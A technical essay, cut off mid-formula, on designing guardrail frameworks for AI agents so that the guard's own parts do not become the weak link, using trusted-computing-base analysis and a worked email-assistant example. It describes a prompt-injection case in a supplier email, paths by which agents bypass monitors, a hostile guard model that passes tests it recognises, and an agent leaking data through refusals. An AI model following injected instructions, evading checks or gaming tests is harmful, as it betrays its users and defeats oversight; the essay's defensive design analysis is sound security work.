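# Designing a guardrail framework whose own components are not the weak link

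## What a guardrail framework consists of and what it means to trust a part

A guardrail framework is software that sits around an AI system, inspects its inputs, outputs or intended actions, and blocks whatever a policy forbids. The AI system is usually a large language model in a chatbot or an agent. A chatbot only produces text, so its framework checks for problems such as abuse, advice the operator does not want to give, or a customer's card number in a reply. An agent also takes actions, some of which cannot be undone, such as sending an email. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that carry out a user's task by repeatedly calling tools, which can be anything from a web browser to a compiler. A tool call is a structured request to run one of these outside functions. *Google's Approach for Secure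 AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive) treats rogue actions and the disclosure of sensitive data as the two central risks in agent security.

To do its job, a guardrail framework reads everything the agent reads, often holds the agent's passwords, and makes the final decision on what happens. A fault in the framework can therefore do more harm than a fault in the agent. Whether the framework is a defence or another weakness depends on how many of its parts must work correctly and how good the reasons are for thinking that they do.

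### Frameworks in use

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, an open-source library, shows the usual layout. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* places it between an application and the models, tools and document stores the application uses, with five kinds of checkpoint, called rails. Input rails inspect the user's message before the model receives it, retrieval rails filter documents before they enter the prompt, dialog rails steer the conversation, execution rails check tools and their inputs and outputs, and output rails inspect the answer. The framework also has a configuration that lists the models, prompts and rules, a runtime that loads the configuration and runs the checks in order, and a set of outside services, some of them separate models that only classify text.

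Some components that look like routine infrastructure also make policy decisions. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) points out that NeMo Guardrails chooses the policy for each exchange by nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored policy whose numerical representation is closest to the conversation's. It then enforces that policy by prompting a model. Both steps are probabilistic, and an error in choosing the policy does as much harm as an error in applying it.

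Other products divide the work differently. Microsoft ships its Agent Governance Toolkit as nine separately installable packages, including a policy engine that intercepts agents' actions. Many deployments have no single guardrail product. Microsoft says that agent security ends up spread across system prompts, callbacks, application code, classifiers and policy engines, with nothing that states how the pieces fit together. Anyone who wants to know what such a deployment depends on has to trace an action through it by hand.

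### One email from proposal to verdict

Suppose a company gives each employee an assistant that reads web pages and the employee's email, sends messages, and edits files on the company's shared drive. The policy on outgoing mail has four rules. The assistant may email colleagues without restriction. It may email outsiders only if their addresses are on a list of known contacts. It needs the employee's consent to attach a file to an outside message. It may never send files labeled "confidential" outside the company.

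An employee asks the assistant to answer a supplier who wants the delivery schedule. The supplier's email first goes through the *input parser*, code that turns raw mail, web pages and attachments into text a model can read. The text then goes to a *guard model*, a separate machine-learning model that classifies content or actions as acceptable or not. It classifies this text as acceptable. The assistant's own model then reads the email, locates the schedule on the drive and produces a tool call to send an email, specifying the address, the text and the file to attach.

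Before anything is sent, the parser splits the call into fields for recipient, body and attachment. *Orchestrating code*, the ordinary program that runs the checks and combines their answers, passes the fields to the guard model, which now scores the proposed action. To spare its staff, the company has set a shortcut that lets a call skip the consent step if the guard model scores it as routine. This call scores as unusual, so the shortcut does not apply. Next, the *policy engine*, program code with no learned model in it, compares the fields with the written rules. The recipient is on the contact list, the file has no confidential label, and there is an attachment, so the result is "allow, if the employee consents". The rules, the contact list, the guard model's threshold and the shortcut are all stored in the *configuration*, a handful of files that administrators can edit.

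The next step is *human approval*. The assistant's model writes a two-line summary of the message, and a window shows it to the employee above yes and no buttons. The employee clicks yes. The orchestrating code then passes the combined verdict to the *enforcement point*, the code that either sends the message or drops it. To send it, the enforcement point needs a *key*, the secret that proves to the mail server that the request comes from the company's assistant. A *log* entry records the call, the verdict and the full message. If the policy engine had found a confidential label, the enforcement point would have dropped the message and returned a refusal to the assistant, but the log would still have kept a copy of the message.

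The *update channel* delivers new versions of the code, the guard model and the rules to the server, so it could have altered every step of the exchange even though it played no part in it.

In this first design, everything runs as one program on one server. The framework is a library inside the same process as the assistant, and both can read the memory that holds the keys. This arrangement is the easiest to install, and NVIDIA offers its library both in this form and on a separate server. Using one guard model for both input and output is also realistic. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a framework for production use, compares four architectures and chooses the same language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, for both checks because it balances speed, simple deployment and breadth across different agents. The drawback is that the two checks share blind spots, so a text that gets past the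 input check is more likely than average to get past the output check.

### Prompt injection

Suppose an intruder has taken over the supplier's mailbox, and the email asking about the schedule also contains a passage telling the assistant to send the customer list. If the assistant follows it, this is a prompt injection, in which an AI system reads instructions hidden in other material and follows them as if they came from its user. A guard model that reads the same email is exposed to the same passage. The weakness is hard to remove because the same mechanism makes agents useful. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to summarise one entry in a software project's issue tracker, discovers that it depends on another, and summarises both. This change is welcome, even though text on a web page has altered the agent's task. They argue that welcome and hostile changes differ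 in where the instruction came from and how far it moves the task, but current agents have no dependable record of an instruction's source. They compare the problem to web browsers, which also run strangers' code but confine it in sandboxes and check its source, protections that agents mostly lack.

### Trusted and trustworthy

Security engineers distinguish between trusted and trustworthy components. In *Security Engineering*, Ross Anderson adopts the definitions of the US National Security Agency (NSA): a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. In his example, an NSA employee caught selling key material to a foreign diplomat is trusted but not trustworthy. A system's design determines which parts are trusted, whether or not anyone has examined them. Engineers can't promise that most software won't fail, so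 in practice a part counts as trustworthy when there is good reason to rely on it, such as a proof, exhaustive tests or a close reading of the code by several people.

The trusted parts together make up the trusted computing base, or TCB. The glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* from NIST, the American standards institute, defines it as all the hardware, firmware and software protection mechanisms in a computer system that together enforce the policy. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) defines it as the small amount of hardware and software that security depends on, as distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave without harming security. The second definition is safer for guardrail frameworks because it includes parts such as the input parser, which nobody would list among the protection mechanisms. If the parser misreads the recipient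 field, the policy engine approves one address while the message goes to another.

Lampson and colleagues add that when parts outside the TCB fail, the system may refuse access it should have granted but must never grant access it should have refused. Without the company's shortcut, the guard model in the example could only add refusals to those of the policy engine, so its mistakes would lose some messages. With the shortcut, which is one line of configuration, a score of "routine" removes the consent step. A mistake by the model can then let a file out, so this large language model is now part of the TCB.

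The TCB differs slightly from the *decision path*, which is every component whose behaviour can change whether an action goes ahead. The guard model is on the decision path with or without the shortcut, because its refusals also change the outcome. The log is not on the decision path, because it writes its entry after the verdict. But the log is in the TCB, because it keeps full copies of messages, including those the policy engine stopped, and anyone who copies it has the confidential files.

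A third term is *attack surface*. NIST's entry for it, which collects wording from several standards, defines it as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. The assistant's attack surface includes the inbox, every web page it opens, files that outsiders share, the administrators' accounts and the servers that supply updates. The parser deserves particular suspicion because it is trusted and handles every byte that strangers send.

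### The reference monitor

The standard for a check that deserves its place in the TCB comes from a study for the United States Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the danger was a user with a legitimate account who wrote programs to subvert the controls. An agent that may act on a stranger's instructions is in much the same position. James P. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with a list of what that user may do. The mechanism that carries this out has to meet three requirements:

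1. It must be tamper-proof. If someone can alter the mechanism, its verdicts are worth nothing.
2. It must always be invoked. If it is suspended for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other requirements themselves.
3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

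Anderson applied the requirements to a computer of the time, the HIS 635, and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check did not always run. If the operating system itself was counted as the mechanism, it was far too large to analyze completely, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. The system was also open to tampering, since a number of penetration exercises had already succeeded.

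The company's assistant does no better. It shares a process with its guard, so code on the assistant's side can alter the guard. One of the trusted parts is a language model, which nobody can test completely. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a monitor that correctly refuses 99 per cent of forbidden requests leaves an attacker the remaining one per cent to look for. The assistant can also bypass the check, because its process can read the mail key and contact the mail server directly. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) count 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect, including background processes that outlive the call that started them and jobs handed to a scheduler. By their analysis, five of these paths escape the check at every placement they considered except the kernel, the core of the operating system.

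The 1972 concept also assumes that the system identifies each user correctly, that locks and procedures protect the machine, that the communication lines are safe and that the hardware works. A guardrail framework inherits all of these assumptions, so a click on "yes" can be trusted only as far as the login of the person who clicked.

### Five principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, acknowledged that no one knew how to build a system without flaws, and offered eight design principles that make flaws fewer and less serious. Five apply directly to guardrail frameworks.

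*Economy of mechanism* means keeping the design as small and simple as possible. This helps any program, but Saltzer and Schroeder had a reason specific to protection. An error that opens a forbidden path does not show up in normal use, because normal users do not try forbidden things. Someone has to find it by reading the code line by line, which is practical only when the code is small.

*Fail-safe defaults* means that a system refuses everything it does not explicitly permit. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If someone leaves an address off a list of permitted contacts, an employee complains the same day that a message did not go out. When the list is of forbidden addresses, a message to an address missing from it goes out and nobody notices. The company's contact list follows the principle, but a guard model that passes any content without signs of being bad does not.

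*Complete mediation* requires a check on every access to every object, during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that reuse the results of earlier checks to save time. If the orchestrating code stores the result "this supplier is a known contact" for a day, and an administrator removes the supplier from the contact list at noon, the assistant can keep writing to that supplier until the stored result expires.

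*Least privilege* gives each program and each user only the rights that the job requires. It limits the damage from an error and shortens the list of programs to audit when a right has been misused. A mail key that can send as any employee breaks the principle if the assistant writes for only one. Agents make the principle harder to apply because the job changes with every request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to post a comment on one entry in an issue tracker. The agent needs to open that entry and write in the comment box, and it needs no other access to the site. The user's next request may require different rights, and by then the agent has already read text from strangers.

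*Separation of privilege* requires approval from two separate parties, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to authorize an action. The policy engine and the employee each give one approval, but the employee relies on a summary from the assistant's model. An attacker who controls that model through a prompt injection can therefore also influence the employee's decision.

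Saltzer and Schroeder meant the principles as warnings, and thought a violation should prompt designers to look again carefully. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege and separation of privilege had become standard practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had not caught on. The latter two correspond to two of Anderson's three requirements, that the mechanism be small and that its check always run.

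### What must be trusted in the first design

A part belongs on the list if its failure, or an attacker's control of it, could let mail or files leave in breach of the company's four rules. As first drawn, the assistant depends on all of the following:

- the input parser, which determines what recipient and attachment the later checks see;
- the assistant's own model, because it writes the summary on which the employee's consent rests;
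- the code around that model and every software library loaded with it, which share a process with the guard and can use the mail key without any check;
- the file-editing tool, because the confidential labels are on files that the assistant can edit;
- the guard model, because a score of "routine" waives consent;
- the orchestrating code, which runs the checks and combines their answers;
- the policy engine;
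- the enforcement point;
- the configuration, including the contact list and the shortcut, and every administrator who can change it;
- the keys, and the memory and files that hold them;
- the update channel, with the suppliers of the code, the guard model and the rules;
- the log, which holds copies of everything;
- the employee who approves, and the login that identifies the employee;
- the operating system, the hardware and the mail server underneath.

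## Why attackers aim at the guard

Of the fourteen things the company has to trust, nine belong to the guardrail framework, not the assistant. The framework is a better target than the assistant it protects because it reads hostile input by design, it runs with high privilege, one copy protects many systems, and people and programs believe its output. Firewalls and virus scanners share these properties, and attackers have been exploiting them for years.

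### What an attacker gains

A guard has to process suspicious material in order to screen it. An outsider who knows one employee's email address can therefore send text and attachments of their choosing to the input parser and the guard model without a password.

The framework's privileges make it a valuable target. An attacker who controls only the assistant's model still has to get a forbidden message past the checks, but one who controls the framework has the mail key and can send the message directly, or copy confidential files from the log.

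All the company's employees depend on the same server, and other companies run the same code and the same guard model. An attack that works against one company will probably work against the others, so an attacker has good reason to spend a long time looking for one. An attacker can also get a copy of the code and the model and practise on them in private.

Finally, a verdict of "allow" ends the inquiry. The enforcement point sends the message, and anyone who later checks the log finds an approved action. An employee who sees the consent window may reasonably assume that the earlier checks found nothing wrong, and a score of "routine" removes even that window. Somebody usually complains when ordinary software breaks, but nobody has a reason to complain when a subverted guard approves forbidden mail along with permitted mail.

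### Three kinds of evidence from ordinary security products

Antivirus engines showed the danger early. An engine has to unpack and interpret files in dozens of formats, and for years vendors ran that code with some of the highest privileges on the machine. In 2015 and 2016, Tavis Ormandy and other researchers at Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws, reported serious faults in engines from ESET, Kaspersky and Symantec. Symantec's consumer and corporate products shared one engine and therefore its faults, and on Windows part of that engine ran inside the kernel. An emailed file could be enough for an attack even if the victim never opened it, because the scanner read it.

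The vendors patched the individual faults, but the more lasting remedy was the sandbox, a confined process with few rights. In October 2018 Microsoft announced that its Windows antivirus could inspect files in a sandbox, separate from the code that needs high privilege. The scanner still read hostile files on a vast number of machines, but an attacker who took over the inspecting code gained much less.

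Some parsers still run without a sandbox. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a Samsung phone service that provides AI features to other apps and regularly scans the phone's images. Its image parser had no sandbox, and a single memory error let attackers reach every picture and video in the phone's media store. The design broke Google's "Rule of 2", under which code may have at most two of three features: handling untrustworthy input, using a language that permits memory errors, and running with high privilege. The company's input parser already has the first and third.

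Google's Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023 (Charrier et al.). It defines a zero-day as a vulnerability that someone maliciously exploited before a patch was publicly available. Of the 90, 43 affected enterprise technology, a record in both number and share, and 21 of those 43 were in security and networking products.

Charrier and colleagues name a lack of input validation and incomplete authorization as common flaws in these 21 cases. The products accepted data without checking it properly, or did not fully check whether the sender was entitled to make the request. These are embarrassing mistakes in products meant to inspect traffic and control access. Command injection was also common across web-facing enterprise appliances. In this kind of attack, a program runs a stranger's text as a command, much as an agent does in a prompt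 injection.

Spies seem to find security appliances and edge devices, which sit at the boundary of a network, especially useful to attack. Google could attribute 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, including 15 to state-sponsored espionage groups, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). Just over half of those groups' attributed exploitation targeted these devices, though that is perhaps only eight cases.

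The count also covers only exploitation that somebody detected and disclosed. Most edge devices lack the monitoring software that watches ordinary computers for intruders, so Google thinks its figure of 14 zero-days in such devices is probably too low. The count puts security and networking products in one category, so the 21 may include plain routers as well as firewalls. It doesn't measure how many victims each flaw had, how many such products are in use or how many attacks they stopped. The figures are good evidence that capable attackers will use unpublished flaws against this kind of equipment, but they don't show whether protective products are more fragile than other software.

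An attacker who can send updates through a supplier's update channel does not need a flaw in the product itself. OPSSHIELD's cPGuard is a security suite for Linux web-hosting servers, with a malware scanner and a firewall. Zorz (2026), in *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers*, reports that the attacker registered as a customer under a false identity, ordered a free trial and used it to study how the software communicates with the licensing system. The attacker uploaded fake updates early on November 2, 2026, about ten hours after the first probe. About 2,950 servers installed the fake update in a little over 70 minutes and ran it as root, the account with unlimited rights on a Linux machine.

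The fake update collected password hashes (scrambled passwords) and keys for remote login and cloud storage, and it left a hidden way back in. The servers accepted the update because it came through the channel they relied on for protection. The stolen data also went to an unremarkable destination, OPSSHIELD's own licensing server, where the attacker collected it through a compromised account (OPSSHIELD, *cPGuard security advisory*, 2026).

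The amount of data the attacker obtained is less certain than the number of servers exposed. OPSSHIELD cautioned that an affected version in a server's update history does not prove that data left the server. The Hacker News' *cPGuard Update Channel Hijacked to Backdoor Linux Servers and Collect Password Hashes* (2026) reports that the attacker is confirmed to have retrieved 32 files. In early November, OPSSHIELD still did not know how the attacker had obtained the key to its update storage, but its customers had to install the repair through the same updater.

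The company's assistant also depends on an update channel, and guardrail software is not immune to attack. Attackers have compromised Guardrails AI (a library of checks for language models), the vulnerability scanner Trivy, and, in both March and October 2026, LiteLLM (a gateway for traffic to models).

### How European and American rules treat protective software

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Makers may assess most products themselves, but the Act has stricter procedures for "important" products. A category of product can count as important because it mainly performs functions critical to the security of other products, networks or services, or because its function carries a significant risk of disrupting, controlling or damaging a large number of other products. The second criterion is close to the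 point about one copy protecting many systems.

Important products fall into two classes, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) describes in detail:

| | Class I | Class II |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Antivirus software, password managers, systems that manage identities and access | Firewalls, intrusion detection and prevention systems |
| Who assesses the product | The maker, if it fully applies recognised standards or certification; otherwise an outside body | An outside body |

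Antivirus software is thus in the milder class, despite the history of its engines.

Neither text mentions guardrail frameworks, so their classification depends on the general test of a product's "core functionality". The description of firewalls includes application firewalls and filters, so it could cover a guardrail sold as a separate server that screens an agent's traffic. A policy engine that decides which agents may use which resources looks more like access management, which is in class I. A guard built into an assistant may fall into neither class, because a product does not become important just by containing an important product. The maker must still show that the whole product is secure, including its parts.

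There is also an exception for free and open-source software, whose makers may assess important products themselves if they publish the technical documentation. This could matter a good deal here because NVIDIA's guardrail library is open source.

The stricter assessments are not yet compulsory. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, the main obligations apply from December 11, 2027. Only the reporting duties are in force so far, since September 11, 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports that a maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or of a severe incident affecting the product's security, and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report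 is due 14 days after a remedy becomes available for a vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident. For a product on the EU market, an attack like the one on cPGuard would now trigger these deadlines.

The American definition of critical software starts from what a component can do. Executive Order 14028, which President Biden signed in 2021, told NIST to write it. Software is critical if it contains, or directly depends on, a component with at least one of five attributes:

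- it runs with elevated privilege or manages privileges;
- it has direct or privileged access to networking or computing resources;
- it controls access to data or to operational technology, such as industrial machinery;
- it performs a function critical to trust;
- it operates outside normal trust boundaries with privileged access.

The company's framework meets at least the third and fourth criteria. It would still be covered if it were built into another product, because the definition includes dependencies. NIST's *Software Security in Supply Chains* tells federal agencies to look for suppliers of components critical to trust wherever in the organisation those components run. The American text suits guardrails better here than the European one, which could miss a guard inside a larger product.

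It has much less force, however. The definition applies to federal agencies and the software they use, and it places no general duty on companies that sell to the public. The order behind it still stands, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction* notes that President Trump's cybersecurity order of June 2025 did not amend it. But in January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew two memoranda on how agencies should obtain assurances from software suppliers, including a standard form on which suppliers attested to secure development. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, called the earlier process burdensome and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still use the form, but each now decides what evidence to ask for. The memorandum does not mention the definition of critical software,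 so the category remains, but agencies may ask less of the suppliers in it.

### Whether a guard can be attacked often and still reduce harm

None of this proves that a company would be safer without a guard. A firewall at the edge of a network attracts attacks partly because it stands in front of everything else, and a count of zero-days leaves out the attacks it stops. A guard makes a company safer if the total harm with it, including any that comes through it, is less than the total harm without it.

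In an invented example, 1,000 assistants each have a 4 per cent chance of leaking their user's files in a given year. A shared guard lowers the chance to 1 per cent, which prevents 30 leaks a year on average. But an intruder who takes over the guard gets the files of all 1,000 users. If the loss per user is the same in both cases, the guard reduces total harm as long as the yearly chance of a takeover is below about 3 per cent.

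The number of assistants cancels out of this calculation. The break-even chance of a takeover is roughly (*p*₀ − *p*₁) / *k*, where *p*₀ is each assistant's yearly risk without the guard, *p*₁ is its risk with a working guard, and *k* is the damage per user in a takeover divided by the damage per user in an ordinary leak. If a takeover does five times as much damage per user, because the intruder also gets the keys and the log, the break-even chance falls from 3 per cent to 0.6 per cent. The number of assistants still matters indirectly, since a guard in front of more of them is worth more to attackers and probably draws more determined ones. Taking the mail key away from the guard would lower both *k* and the appeal of attacking it.

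Finding the real numbers would require comparing similar systems with and without the guard, over the same period and against the same attackers. A large company could switch the guard on in its departments in random order and record every loss, whatever the route of attack, as well as the cost of legitimate messages it blocked. Comparing companies that bought a guard with companies that did not would give much weaker evidence. The buyers may be more careful, or may have bought it because they were already under attack. They also keep better logs, so they discover losses that an unguarded company would never notice.

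Takeovers would be hard to measure even with a random rollout, because they are rare and hit many systems at once. One intrusion compromised all 2,950 cPGuard servers, so they count as one event when estimating how often suppliers lose control of their updates. A usable estimate would need records from many independent suppliers over several years.

A framework designer would learn more if there were a third group of departments whose guard ran the same checks in a separate process, without the mail key. Few companies will let an agent send mail with no checks, but they can choose how much a guard is able to do when someone takes it over. Charrier and colleagues similarly advise organisations to separate firewalls and remote-access gateways from their most important systems, so that an intruder who captures one cannot easily move on to those systems.

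## Working out what must be trusted and reducing it

How much an intruder gains by taking over part of a guard depends on what that part can do. A designer can work this out for each part in advance, then change the design so that fewer parts can break the policy.

### The hostile-part test

A part is in the TCB if an attacker who controlled it completely could cause a forbidden action to run while every other part worked as designed. The supplier's reputation doesn't matter at this stage, because this test concerns only what the part could do. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, uses nearly the same criterion when it defines the TCB as the components whose compromise undermines security. Christodorescu and colleagues instead describe the TCB as whatever the attacker cannot influence. Designers want trusted parts to have this property, and the test identifies which parts need it.

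All fourteen items on the company's list meet the test. For example, a hostile policy engine could return "allow" for every request, and a hostile enforcement point could ignore the engine's decision. Recording each part's routes to a breach helps, because a part comes off the list only when it has none left. The assistant's model has two: it can produce a summary that misleads the employee, and it can call the file-editing tool to delete a "confidential" label.

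A list of trusted components can easily omit whatever the framework itself depends on. *AGATE* (2026), which describes a defence that watches agents' tool calls, excludes most of the agent's surrounding software from its trusted computing base (TCB) but warns that the defence still depends on the components that intercept calls and deliver approvals. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running agents under tight permissions, gives an unusually candid list of what must be trusted, including the Python interpreter, the storage system, the host operating system and the human operator when they approve something.

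Testing parts one at a time can also miss parts that are dangerous only in combination. If two policy engines both had to approve every message, neither could release a forbidden one alone, so both would stay off the list, even though an attacker who controlled both could send anything. To catch such cases, the designer finishes by assuming that every part left off the list is hostile at the same time, and checks whether together they could release a forbidden message.

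The result also depends on the policy. The company's four rules cover only outgoing mail, so a hostile model could send data out in a web request without breaking them. The rules also allow it to paste confidential text into the body of an email to a known contact. If the company widens its policy to forbid these, it has to run the test again, and the list may grow.

### Four reductions

The easiest change is to remove something the job doesn't need. The company stops storing full messages in the log and records only the time, the recipient, the verdict and the file's number. It replaces the model's summary with a window, drawn by the framework, that shows the actual recipient, attachment and text. It also removes the assistant's permission to change labels, which the file server now keeps where only staff can edit them. The log and the assistant's own model then come off the list of components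 that must be trusted. But investigators can no longer read messages the guard stopped, and employees have to read a whole email instead of a two-line summary.

*Isolating* a part means running it where it cannot reach the keys or the other parts' memory. The company moves the framework into a separate process, gives the mail key only to the enforcement point, and blocks the assistant's process from contacting the mail server. Hostile code running alongside the assistant's model can still propose any message, but must submit it for checking. The assistant's surrounding code and the file-editing tool therefore no longer need to be trusted. The company also puts the code that opens strangers' attachments in a sandbox. The code that splits tool calls into fields must still be trusted, because it determines which recipient the policy engine checks.

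For the third change, the company deletes the "routine" shortcut. This makes the guard model a *veto-only* component, which can refuse an action but can never permit one that another component refused. The guard model comes off the list, but the configuration stays, partly because anyone who can edit it could put the shortcut back.

Finally, the company *narrows* what passes between the parts. The assistant used to write its tool calls as free text. Now it fills in a form with the recipient's number from the address list, the file's number and the text of the message. The policy engine reads this form and the enforcement point builds the email from it, so no separate parser can misread the recipient.

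The table marks the parts that are still in the TCB after each change.

| Part | First design | Remove | Isolate | Veto-only | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | ● | | | | |
| Assistant's own model | ● | | | | |
| Code and libraries around that model | ● | ● | | | |
| File-editing tool | ● | ● | | | |
| Guard model | ● | ● | ● | | |
| Input parser | ● | ● | ● | ● | |
| Orchestrating code | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
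| Policy engine | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| Enforcement point | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| Configuration and administrators | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| Keys | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| Update channel | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| Employee and login | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| Operating system, hardware, servers | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| **Total** | **14** | **12** | **10** | **9** | **8** |

Some of this trust has just moved to the file server, which now keeps the labels and so appears with the mail server in the last row. The employee's login remains because an intruder who has it can give the consent that the third rule requires, but still can't release a confidential file or add a new contact.

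*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar reduction to an API router, a gateway that forwards agents' requests to model providers. Like a guard, a router reads everything and holds keys. A dishonest operator can rewrite a tool call on its way back to the agent or collect passwords from the traffic. The paper's system, AEGIS, puts only three functions inside an enclave, a part of the computer that the operating system cannot read. The enclave receives the client's connection, relays the bytes unchanged and holds the list of permitted destinations. Logins, billing and the choice of account stay outside, on a machine that the design treats as hostile.

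That machine communicates with the enclave through eighteen fields, none of which can hold a network address or any of the conversation. It can choose only among three approved destinations, so it has at most 1.58 bits of influence over where each request goes. AEGIS blocked all four kinds of attack that the researchers tried, each of which worked on an ordinary router. The protection added about 2 milliseconds to a small request. The hostile machine can still make requests fail. It can also see the size and timing of the encrypted pieces, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that an observer can sometimes reconstruct text from these.

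The same methods work on models. In *Trident* (2026), only one model reads untrusted data. It has no tools, and program code checks that its answers fit a format fixed before the call. A separate model writes the policy at the start of each task and never sees tool results, so a stranger's email cannot reach it. This second model is still in the TCB by the hostile-part test unless fixed rules limit what it can permit. Isolation makes it harder to corrupt but doesn't reduce what it could do if it were hostile from the start.

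### Veto-only composition

Veto-only parts combine by intersection, so an action goes ahead only if every part permits it. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTKERNEL*, make this a principle of their design for an operating layer between agents and everything they use. They write the permissions in force as

*S*(effective) = *S*(developer) ∩ *S*(operator) ∩ *S*(context)

If the developer allows reading, editing and sending, the operator allows reading and sending, and the current context allows only reading, the agent may only read. Adding another set of permissions can reduce what the agent may do but never expand it.

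Linux developers made the same choice when they began to accept add-on security modules. A slide from a talk on that work, *Authoritative hooks*, explains that modules could veto operations but could not allow new types of access. One reason was the fear that the modules themselves would open security holes. The developer cschaufler (2022), in a comment also titled *Authoritative hooks*, added that modules that could grant access could never have run side by side, since nobody could say what should happen when one granted access and another denied it.

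Landlock is a Linux feature for confining programs. Any program may impose Landlock rules on itself, even one that an attacker may already control (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock LSM*). This is safe because the rules can only add restrictions to those already in force.

An attacker who controls a veto-only part can still do harm by making it refuse everything, which stops the company's outgoing mail. People notice this at once, and the greater danger is that an administrator under pressure may switch the check off or restore the shortcut.

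The guard model can also approve every message. The policy engine still enforces the four rules, but anything else the guard model used to catch now gets through unnoticed. Suppose the company adds a fifth rule against abusive language, which only the guard model can recognise. A guard model that approves everything would then break the policy, so it is in the TCB for that rule even though it can only veto messages. A veto-only component stays out of the TCB only for rules that something else enforces. The company can check for this failure by sending test messages that the guard model should refuse, but a hostile guard model that recognises the tests can pass them.

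Refusals also reveal information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an agent that tries to read a protected file, learns from the wording of the refusal that the file exists, and passes this fact to an outsider in a harmless-looking email. Ordinary data tracking misses the leak because no data came out of the file. Chinaei's system records each refusal and treats the agent's next tool call as possibly influenced by it. It blocked the leak in a test of three scenarios, which is too few to show how often it would also block legitimate calls.

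A simpler precaution is to have every veto send the assistant the same refusal, with no reason given. Even then, a hostile guard model that reads confidential text could leak one bit per message to the assistant by choosing whether to refuse.

### What fewer parts are worth

The numbers in this and the next two subsections are invented, and the calculations assume independence except where they say otherwise. Suppose that any one of *n* trusted parts can break the policy, and that an attacker compromises each with probability *c* over a year. The policy survives only if all of them do, which has probability (1 − *c*)ⁿ, so the risk is

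1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ

With *c* at 2 per cent, the risk is 24.6 per cent for the fourteen parts of the first design, 14.9 per cent for the remaining eight, and 5.9 per cent for a design with three. When *n* and *c* are small, the risk is close to *n* times *c*, so halving the number of parts reduces it about as much as halving *c*.

The formula is easy to misuse. Grouping eight parts into three lowers *n* but not the risk, because each group is more likely to be compromised than a single part. Some parts are also at greater risk than others. An update channel that thousands of companies use probably attracts more attackers than a short policy engine on a private server, so a careful estimate uses a separate probability for each part and multiplies their chances of survival.

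The risk that at least one part fails lies between the largest single probability and the sum of them all, whether or not the parts fail independently. For eight parts at 2 per cent each, that is between 2 and 16 per cent. The low end applies when the parts always fail together, for instance because one administrator's password opens them all. The password then needs its own line on the list, probably at more than 2 per cent.

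### When another detector makes things worse

A common response to an imperfect guard model is to add another. Suppose that each detector misses 10 per cent of attacks, and that an attacker has compromised each with probability 2 per cent. (The miss rate is generous. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), two detectors in production use let through 53 to 68 per cent of the attacks that went on to succeed.)

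If all the detectors run in one process, an attacker who compromises one controls them all. An attack is stopped only if nobody has compromised any of the *k* detectors and at least one notices the attack. With *m* for the miss rate, the chance that an attack gets through is

1 − (1 − *c*)ᵏ(1 − *m*ᵏ)

If the detectors are isolated and veto-only, an attacker has to get past each one separately, by compromising it or by being missed. The chance is then

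[1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *m*)]ᵏ

| Detectors | One shared process | Isolated and veto-only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 0.16% |

Adding the third detector to the shared process makes the system less secure. The first two together miss 1 per cent of attacks, so the third can catch at most 0.9 per cent that they would miss, but it adds nearly 2 per cent to the chance of a compromise that disables all three. A detector is worth adding to a shared process only if its extra catches outweigh the extra risk of compromise. Isolating the detectors removes this limit because a hostile detector can then withhold only its own veto.

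### Detectors that miss the same attacks

The falling figures for isolated detectors also assume that a message which gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two detectors that see the same input. If they miss attacks with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then both miss with probability

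*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

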